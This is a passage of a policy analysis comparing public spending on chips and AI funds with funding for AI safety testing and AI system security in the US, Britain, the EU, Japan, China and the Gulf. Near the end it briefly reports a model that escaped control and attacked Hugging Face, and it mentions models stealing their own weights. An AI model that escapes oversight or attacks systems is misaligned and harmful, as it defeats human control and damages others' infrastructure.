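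Some other spending can't be defended this way. Electricity is mostly produced domestically, so power plants should be judged by whether electricity is scarce. The European gigafactories will run on American chips, so Europe will depend on American suppliers as much as before. MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic don't entitle Abu Dhabi to computing power or models in a crisis. Quantum computers, fusion machines and humanoid robots are not yet inputs that anyone could cut off, so the roughly $2 billion that Washington has promised to quantum companies has to be justified as a bet on a future technology.

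## Does any of the money pay for AI safety research and testing?

Almost none of it does. None of the awards and investments described so far for China, the United States, the EU and Japan is mainly for making AI systems safer or testing them. The Gulf funds contribute only indirectly, through their shares in labs that do some safety research. Governments mostly pay for this work through small public agencies. The American agency could spend at most $10 million in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets in a year.

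Two kinds of work count here as AI safety research and testing. The first is research on making AI reliable and controllable, such as training a model not to deceive its users or noticing when an agent does something nobody asked it to do. The second is testing by public bodies to find out what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon, and how it fails. Research that uses AI for other good purposes doesn't count. For example, in October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The laboratory may well save lives, but it is excluded because it won't make any model easier to control.

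### The funds

The chip funds' lack of safety spending is weak evidence of what governments believe about AI safety, because safety is outside the funds' mandates. The Commerce Department, for example, couldn't have used its factory grants to pay for AI testing even if its officials had thought testing was the country's most urgent need.

The lack of identified safety funding is more revealing in investment programs with broader mandates. China's national AI industry fund could back a company that tests models, but none of the companies named so far does that. Japan's framework pays for models that could run robots, but it has no identified budget line for checking whether those robots are safe to work beside. Japan does have a testing body outside the framework, the AI Safety Institute, which is hosted by the IPA, the agency that holds the government's shares in Rapidus.

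MGX says its investment in Anthropic's May 2026 round supports safety research. Anthropic does a lot of this research, so some of the money may well have paid for it. But the same is true of money from any Anthropic shareholder, including one with no interest in safety.

Britain also has a state investment fund, and it pays for AI testing separately. In the October package, the Treasury gave another £60 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies, and another £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests models.

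### The American testing centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It is part of NIST, the agency that also runs the CHIPS Act programme. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, more recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

For fiscal 2026, Congress required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement and capped the amount going through the centre at $10 million, according to the budget text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

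The administration has asked for more in fiscal 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing paper, puts the request at $27 million, including an increase of about $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for evaluating the capabilities and weaknesses of American and foreign systems and the threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values", so not all of the increase is for safety. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million, probably because the committee counts a $0.9 million adjustment separately.

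The request would cut NIST's budget by 54 percent, or by 28 percent if one-off projects chosen by members of Congress are left out. Quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million, while AI would gain $17 million. Expanding AI work while cutting other programmes gives it some priority, whatever the size of the sum.

Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. The House's draft gives NIST's laboratories slightly less than the president requested, so expanding the testing centre would mean taking money from other laboratory work. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under temporary funding, agencies usually stay at the previous year's level, which is about $10 million for the centre.

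A separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but the centre would get none of this money until Congress also passed a budget that included it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needs. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many technical experts the centre can hire.

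ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a year without stable leadership at the centre. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that the centre will soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

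### Britain as a yardstick

ABC News reports that $10 million is an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would put that budget at around $80 million, or £60 million. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends roughly 60 times as much as the United States on testing AI, relative to the size of its economy.

The £120 million announced in October comes on top of that. The Treasury didn't say how many years it covers. If it covers three, it would add £40 million a year and bring the institute's annual funding to about £100 million, which is more than Obernolte's $100 million even though Britain has a much smaller AI industry to test.

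Britain also pays for research outside the institute. In 2025 the institute started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, with money from partners including Amazon and Anthropic. ARIA, a government agency for high-risk research, has a £59 million programme that aims to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

Even this budget hasn't produced safety methods that anyone can rely on. The AI Security Institute warned in late November that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister at about the same time (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister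 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### The EU, Japan, China and the Gulf

Figures for the other governments are harder to compare. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the makers of large AI models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on safety. The others work on the rest of the EU's AI rules or on support for European AI. The clearest sum for testing is a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for outside experts to help the office assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. That is about 0.3 percent of the €3.1 billion that the Commission planned for the research part of the Chips Act, though the true share is higher because the €9 million excludes salaries.

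Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and had about 30 staff in late 2025. The government said at the time that it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, with the British institute as its model. Even with 200 staff, the institute would cost about ¥10 billion a year, or about 1 percent of what Rapidus will receive in fiscal 2026. This estimate assumes ¥50 million per person, including computing, which is a generous figure made up for illustration.

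China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, partly as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Members pay for most of the work from their own budgets, so there is no equivalent of the $10 million. The Shanghai laboratory has published tests of dangerous capabilities in advanced models, but it also builds models, and it is unknown how much of its state funding goes to safety.

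In the Gulf, companies mainly test their own AI systems. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi state research centre, signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and G42 has since published a safety framework. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes that formed later in 2024.

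The staff figures in the table are from 2025.

| Body | Money | Staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Unknown | $27 million requested for 2027; bill for $20 million a year |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | About £60 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Another £120 million, announced October 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | €9 million tender for outside experts; salaries extra | More than 125, only some on safety | Unknown |
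| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Part of the IPA's budget | About 30 | About 200 staff |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Members' own budgets | Members' own staff | Unknown |
| Gulf states | No comparable public testing body identified | None identified | Unknown |

### How does testing compare with chips?

Spread evenly over five years, the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for manufacturing is about $7.8 billion a year. The centre's $10 million for testing AI is 0.13 percent of that, or $1 for about every $780 set aside for chip factories. The table shows how the share would change with larger sums.

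| Annual sum | What it is | Share of $7.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's ceiling in fiscal 2026 | 0.13% |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 0.26% |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 0.35% |
| $55 million | Minimum for all of NIST's AI research, fiscal 2026 | 0.71% |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 1.3% |

The comparison is fair in one respect, because both figures are amounts that Congress allowed the same agency to spend, rather than money paid out. The timing makes little difference. Congress provided $19 billion of the factory money in the first year and $5 billion in each of the other four, so the centre's funding would equal 0.2 percent of the factory money for fiscal 2026 alone. The centre received about $30 million in three years, which is 0.08 percent of the full $39 billion.

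The factory figure excludes the tax credit. The testing figure excludes safety research funded by the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department, and any testing by intelligence agencies, whose budgets are secret. Counting all of this would change the share, but the two figures would be close only if the uncounted safety spending came to several billion dollars a year, and there is no sign of that.

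A more serious problem is that the ratio depends as much on the chip money as on the safety money. Britain's 2023 chip strategy promised up to £1 billion over a decade, or about £100 million a year. By the same method, Britain's institute gets about 60 percent as much as its chip industry. That ratio is hundreds of times the American one mostly because Britain decided not to pay for leading-edge factories, not because its government worries that much more about safety.

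The $5 billion for AI in science that Kovac describes avoids some of these problems because it also pays for researchers and computing rather than factories. It is 500 times the centre's 2026 budget, though it may cover more than one year.

### Does a small budget mean little concern?

The simplest reading of these numbers is that Washington doesn't think safety limits what it can do with AI. Builders can skip safety work, so it hardly limits how much AI a country can build. But safety problems could limit how much of that AI gets used, if hospitals, banks and armies can't trust the systems or a serious accident leads governments to shut them down. A government that expected this would presumably pay to find the problems early.

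One objection is that a small budget could be enough for testing, which needs skilled people more than buildings. The president's request partly supports this. It adds $16 million and 34 staff positions, or about $470,000 per position, including computing and other costs. At that rate, even Obernolte's $100 million would pay for only about 210 people. A fully funded centre would still cost about 1 percent as much as the chip programme, so an analyst can infer almost nothing from the 0.13 percent alone.

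Comparing the centre's funding with the cost of its work is more useful. If Obernolte is right, the centre has about a tenth of what it needs. The big factory awards cover a similar fraction of each project. Companies pay the rest of those projects, but nobody does so for a public testing centre. Obernolte's figure is an estimate, and he has admitted that the right amount isn't known yet. But the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wants more than $20 million, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported $100 million.

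Testing is also getting more expensive. A tester can check a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question in seconds, but an agent may work on a task for hours, and the tester has to run the agent many times and then find out what it did.

An investment fund is the wrong way to pay for publicly funded AI safety work, because nobody can buy shares in a government laboratory and a fund that has to earn a return won't pay for research it gives away. That explains why the Big Fund and MGX don't pay for testing, but not why the agencies that should pay for it have so little money. Funds could invest in private companies that test AI, a business that should grow as more rules require audits. That would be awkward for MGX, which would then own parts of both AI labs and the firms that examine them.

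### Companies paying for their own audits

Governments can also get AI companies to pay for audits and testing, which costs governments little. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and Chinese rules require companies to test their chatbots before launch, mostly for forbidden content.

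AI companies can afford to pay for tests and know their own models best, which is a good argument for a small public budget. In the model in Section 2, public money for testing would partly displace money that companies now have to spend. But a company that pays its auditor can also choose a lenient one. Accounting has long had this problem, and after the Enron scandal the United States created a public board to inspect auditors. The board's budget in 2025 was about $400 million, mostly from fees on listed companies, or about 40 times the AI centre's. Company-paid audits worked better once somebody independent checked them, but the checks required a large staff.

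AI has no such board yet. ABC News reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies keep to the accord, which Trump described as "tremendous self-policing". The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Audits paid for by companies make NIST's centre more necessary, because the government needs people who know enough to write standards that a company can't satisfy on paper while its models misbehave. The centre is the obvious place for them. The government could charge the companies a fee to keep the cost off its own budget, as it does with accounting.

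### Can the agencies use more money?

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House committee in July 2026 that governments struggle to recruit people who can test AI systems, because such people can easily earn more at private companies. He would like experts to join for limited "tours of duty". The difficulty of recruiting might make it hard to spend more, and a centre that has lost two directors in a year probably couldn't have spent ten times its budget well in 2026.

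That argument supports gradual growth, but the centre did not grow at all for three years while AI systems improved enormously. If an agency can only absorb a little more money each year, a government that wants it to be large by 2028 should start early. Congress is also responsible for part of the limit, because it could lift the cap on expert hires at no cost but has left that for later. Britain has shown that a government can build up such a body quickly, with an institute that began in 2023, the same year as the American one.

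American officials don't claim that the centre has enough money. At the July hearing Kratsios said that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He had a reason to avoid the subject, since the same administration had asked Congress to cut NIST in half. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. In April 2026 a group of 26 organisations, including the software industry's trade association and the advocacy group that published the letter (ARI 2026), asked Congress to increase the centre's budget. Some of this support may be self-interested, since Obernolte is working on a draft law that would make the centre permanent and override many state AI laws, which large AI companies would welcome.

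So the claim that Washington regards safety as a solved problem is wrong, or at least too simple. But statements are easy to make, and some of the government's decisions contradicted them even when acting consistently would have required no new money. The government fired the centre's director, which left the post empty in April, and reports the centre had already written were not released. Cheap testing, unsuitable funds and slow hiring can't explain either decision.

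A better explanation is that Washington cares more about learning what AI systems can do than about telling the public. Gates and Szakal list what the new money would pay for, including work on cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of advanced Chinese models. They say the purpose is to speed up American AI and its "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A government with those aims would want testers close to the White House and wouldn't mind much if they stopped publishing. It would also see testing mainly as part of the competition with China, which would explain why it asked for a larger centre while the centre was losing its leaders.

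The summer's accidents gave both governments a reason to act. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, and Obernolte immediately cited the attack as a reason to support the centre. Britain responded within about three months, announcing £120 million for its institute in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links that announcement to the same kind of incident. By early December the American centre's budget had not changed. The speed of the British increase is fairly good evidence that ministers there think the danger is real.

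Britain has another motive for funding AI testing. It has no leading-edge chip factories, and American companies make most of the models it uses, so testing is one of the few ways it can influence them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. At about £60 million a year, the institute is a cheap way to maintain that contact. Even a British government that thought AI was perfectly safe might fund it for this reason, though it probably wouldn't increase the funding so sharply.

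## Does any of the money pay for security?

Some of the money pays for security, but very little of it protects AI. The US government is paying Intel $3.2 billion to make chips the armed forces can trust. None of the funds described so far has disclosed a sum for protecting AI models, or the data centres that run them, from theft and attack. Most of what officials call security spending goes to ordinary factories, because governments fear losing access to foreign chips.

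### Three meanings of security

Officials use the word "security" for three aims. *Supply security* means a country can still get chips during a war or an embargo. *Hardware security* means the chips are genuine and nobody has added a hidden circuit or altered them on the way. *AI system security* means protecting data centres and model files from theft and attack. A model file holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it.

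A government can achieve one of these kinds of security without the others. A factory in Texas improves supply security even if a dishonest employee tampers with its chips. A hacker with a stolen password can still take a model from a data centre full of genuine chips.

Officials mostly use the word "security" to refer to supply. Of the 19 companies that won American factory awards by January 2025, NIST mentions national security in describing three: Texas Instruments, Hemlock and Edwards Vacuum, which together won $1.95 billion. In each case NIST's reason is domestic production, and it doesn't mention tampering, theft or hacking. For example, it describes Edwards's award as "strengthening U.S. economic and national security" because nobody in the United States makes the vacuum pumps that chip factories need.

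European and Japanese law is clearer that "security" means security of supply. To qualify for subsidies under the EU's Chips Act, a first-of-a-kind factory must contribute to the "security of supply and resilience" of the EU's chip industry. Japan's economic security law of 2022 aims for a "stable supply" of important goods, including chips. Supply security is a reasonable thing to pay for, but counting all the money labelled "security" would greatly overestimate how much is spent on protecting AI.

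### Secure Enclave

Secure Enclave is by far the largest hardware security programme among these funds. The Pentagon runs it to make advanced chips that meet military requirements, according to Albon (2024) in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*. When Intel won the award, it described the purpose as "trusted manufacturing of leading-edge semiconductors" for the US government (Intel, 2024). An earlier Pentagon programme, RAMP-C, let companies design prototype chips for 18A, Intel's newest process. Smith (2026) reports in *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave* that RAMP-C has finished and its customers can now move into Secure Enclave to make chips in larger numbers.

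The programme is funded with about 8 percent of the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for manufacturing. Fortune (2024) reported that this followed a dispute over which agency was responsible. In March of that year, Bloomberg had reported that the Pentagon had dropped a plan to pay $2.5 billion of the cost. The Pentagon may have had more urgent uses for the money, or guessed that the Commerce Department would pay if it didn't. Either way, the programme is weaker evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than its size suggests.

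The $3.2 billion is now part of the price of the government's Intel stake, but Intel still has to deliver the secure chips to earn it. Shares are held in escrow and released gradually as the government pays for Intel's work. Intel's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that it released 13 million shares, for which the government paid about $270 million at the agreed $20.47 each. On June 27, 143 million of the original 156 million or so were still in escrow, so the government had paid only about 8% of the $3.2 billion.

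Intel's shares have risen sharply since the deal, giving the programme a large paper profit, so its cost is weak evidence of what Washington would give up for secure chips. Secure Enclave also does not cover the accelerators in commercial data centres, most of which TSMC makes.

### Trusting a factory or testing the chip

The older way to get secure chips is to approve a factory and its staff and then trust what they make. BAE Systems' New Hampshire plant is one such "trusted foundry", and its $35.5 million award pays for newer equipment. NIST says even this award will bring a "more resilient semiconductor supply chain" as well as better service to defence programmes. The department has also proposed up to $70 million for MACOM, which makes radar chips at two trusted plants.

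The US government had doubts about this model before it made the awards. In a slide presentation, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency said the trusted foundry model "no longer meets our needs" (DCSA 2021). Trusted plants couldn't make the most advanced chips, and companies saw no business case for running one. The agency wanted to move to "zero trust", which means assuming that no part is safe until somebody has tested it. Secure Enclave addresses the complaint about old technology because it uses Intel's new process, but the government still has to trust the factory.

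OBSIDIA's letter of intent, for up to $34 million, fits the newer approach. The company is developing a way to find counterfeit and maliciously altered parts without damaging them, and NIST wants it to help trace where parts came from. The deal makes up 4 percent of the July 2026 package and 0.8 percent of the $4.2 billion in research deals that the department has announced since late 2025. It is the only hardware security project among those deals. Washington has committed about 95 times as much to the trusted plants of Intel and BAE as it has offered for testing. Testing should be much cheaper than building plants, but $34 million is still a small sum for checking parts from a worldwide supply chain.

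In 2023, a group of former FBI agents, analysts and military officials asked the White House to set aside part of the $11 billion research budget for chip security, according to Semafor's *Ex-FBI officials lay out security demands for companies*. They feared that hackers or foreign states would put backdoors into chips. Research on detecting tampering already exists. At a session described by NIST (2026), an IBM engineer presented a way to detect it from measurements that a factory takes while making the chips.

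### China, the EU and Japan

China uses one phrase, "secure and controllable", for both supply security and hardware security, and its 2015 national security law applies the phrase to core information technology. It enforces the idea mainly through purchasing. In December 2023 a government testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" processors for official computers, all designed by Chinese companies. One of those companies, Hygon, built its early processors from a design licensed from AMD, so Chinese control evidently matters more for inclusion than Chinese origin. Agencies pay for these computers out of their own budgets, and there is no reliable total for the spending.

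Beijing also worries about tampering. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, which also helped the government's effort to get companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

The United States also has a purchasing rule that mixes the two aims. Federal officials have proposed restrictions on buying products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, citing the risk of tampering. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, supported the restrictions partly for that reason and partly because China wants to dominate the market for basic chips. Tampering and market dominance are separate problems, and each would matter without the other.

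None of the EU or Japanese programmes described so far is like Secure Enclave. Germany's research ministry has funded work on "trustworthy electronics", including ways to detect manipulated parts, but on a far smaller scale. In Japan, the IPA certifies IT products against an international security standard, but the government hasn't said it will pay Rapidus for tamper-proof chips. Europe and Japan may spend less on chip security partly because they buy many of their weapons from the United States.

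### Data centres and model files

The United States has come closest to a plan for protecting AI systems. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. That would be level 5, the highest, on a scale for protecting model weights published by RAND, a research organisation. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. The plan set no budget for these data centres, and it doesn't cover the commercial ones where companies train and run most advanced models.

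So far the plan has mainly produced guidance, which private companies don't have to follow. NIST held a workshop in July 2026 where speakers presented standards for both levels, according to its agenda (NIST, 2026). It then published a draft on the security of AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The draft covers attacks on the computing, such as intercepting traffic between sites that train a model together, or sending a model huge numbers of questions to build a copy from the answers. It recommends checking every user and device continuously, and having a person approve critical steps such as releasing a model. It leaves the security of the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to later work.

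Other federal rules are patchy. A law that set cybersecurity and other standards for the government's own data centres was due to expire on September 30, 2026 with no replacement, according to SOFX's *Federal Data Center Rule to Expire With No Replacement* (2026). The administration also wanted to cut more than $700 million from federal cyber defence, according to Wright's *California Building ‘AI Cyber Defense Fund’ to Protect Critical Infrastructure From Hackers* (2026). California's new programme is meant to protect infrastructure, rather than AI companies, from AI-assisted hackers. The British and American testing bodies study how well models can hack, but that work doesn't secure model files.

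Classified spending on AI security could be substantial. The National Security Agency, for instance, has had an AI security centre since 2023 and doesn't publish its budget. Chinese and Gulf security services are even less open. The lack of publicly reported security spending by the funds is therefore good evidence of how the funds use their money, but much weaker evidence of what whole governments spend on security.

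Some Americans want the government to do more to protect AI companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that protecting the leading labs is a national security responsibility that Washington shouldn't leave to the companies. Another proposal is to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as the government already does with energy and banking. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that this would make federal services and tools available for protecting models and data centres, with the cyber-defence agency CISA in charge. CISA would take on another industry while the administration was trying to shrink federal cyber defence.

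*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw 2026) reports that lobbyists want the designation partly to get more funding, and that industry groups want AI companies and federal police to share more information about American citizens. Public distrust of data centres is growing at the same time. A government could help a lab keep foreign spies out of its network without collecting information on people who protest outside, so the objection to surveillance is stronger against some forms of the proposal than others.

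### Security as a condition

Governments can also attach security conditions to something a company wants, at no cost to the fund. Under the "guardrails" on American factory awards, for ten years recipients may not expand their advanced chipmaking in China by more than 5 percent or their older chipmaking there by more than 10 percent, with some exceptions. They also may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations. If a company breaks these rules, the Commerce Department can demand the whole award back.

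Japan requires companies that receive economic security subsidies for chips and some other goods to guard against technology leaks. They must, for example, limit how many employees can see their most important technology and consult the responsible ministry before moving it abroad. Leaks are a risk even among friendly countries. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors detained people suspected of taking TSMC's 2-nanometre trade secrets, and Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taiwanese subsidiary over the case.

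The Gulf conditions are the most relevant to AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* cleared G42 and HUMAIN to buy chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, the wider agreements include terms to stop sensitive technology from reaching hostile countries, but the officials and others who described them wouldn't go into detail. G42 had earlier promised to cut its ties with Huawei. Middle East Institute (2026) urged Washington to publish the requirements so that other Gulf buyers would know what to expect.

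These conditions are mostly meant to keep technology away from China. They also help protect AI systems, because controlling who enters a data centre makes both smuggling and theft harder. But a site could account for every processor and still lose a model file to a hacker. The Gulf terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they address hacking.

Military purchasing rules should come closer to paying for security. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the framework must weigh costs against benefits. Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, says it will cover physical security as well as cybersecurity and become part of suppliers' contracts. A Senate bill would go further by defining the theft of model weights as a type of incident for the Pentagon's AI suppliers,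 including some cases in which the model acts on its own.

### Can conditions do the work of spending?

Conditions work well for measures that companies already know how to take, such as limiting access or vetting staff. AI companies would lose a lot if their models were stolen, so they would pay for much of this anyway, and a public grant would mostly replace their own spending. They have less reason to pay to prevent the harm a stolen model could do to other people. A condition can make them spend more than they otherwise would, although they may ask for a larger subsidy or a higher price in return.

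Checking that companies comply costs public money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a 25 percent increase in the export-control bureau's budget, to $235 million for fiscal 2026, and cited reports that earlier underfunding had contributed to chip smuggling. The bureau has to police exports to the whole world, and the chips the United States cleared for G42 and HUMAIN alone are worth roughly $2.5 billion, more than ten times its budget, at the price per processor implied by Infra's loan to HUMAIN.

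Conditions are also harder to enforce once a company has what it wanted. The Commerce Department gave up its right to reclaim $2.2 billion from Intel when it became a shareholder, though Intel's amended agreement reportedly still limits its expansion in certain countries. Export licences give the US government more lasting leverage, because data centres need new processors every few years and it can refuse to license them. Gulf companies therefore have more reason to keep their promises than an American chipmaker that has already received its grant.

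Companies can't simply buy the hardest protection. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years and help from the intelligence agencies. Companies don't know what foreign spies are planning, and a condition can't give them that knowledge. Level 5 protection is probably the best use for public money, but so far Washington has promised data centres with it only to its own armed forces and intelligence agencies.

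| Public money | What it protects | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Enclave (Intel) | Military chips | $3.2 billion | Committed; about a tenth paid by June 2026 |
| BAE Systems | Military chips | Up to $35.5 million | Committed |
| MACOM | Military chips | Up to $70 million | Proposed |
| OBSIDIA | Detection of fake or altered parts | Up to $34 million | Letter of intent |
| US export-control bureau | Enforcement of all export rules | $235 million | Budget for fiscal 2026 |
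| NIST's data-centre guidance | AI data centres | No separate figure | Draft, August 2026 |
| Funds in China, the EU, Japan and the Gulf | Data centres and model files | None identified | |

Governments are adding computing capacity quickly, and each new site gives thieves another target. Protecting these sites could be expensive. If security added 1 percent (an invented figure) to the roughly $65 billion that HUMAIN's 3 gigawatts would cost, the company would need another $650 million, about as much as Infra has agreed to lend it. The 2026 war damaged Qatar's helium plants, so the Gulf sites could also face physical attack.

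Model theft would hurt the United States in particular, because it works hard to keep advanced chips out of China. A Chinese lab that stole an American model would get the result of the training without needing the chips. The government can reclaim a grant from a company that breaks its promises, but it can't get a copied model back. Inspecting companies before a theft is therefore more useful than penalizing them afterward, and it requires inspectors on the public payroll.
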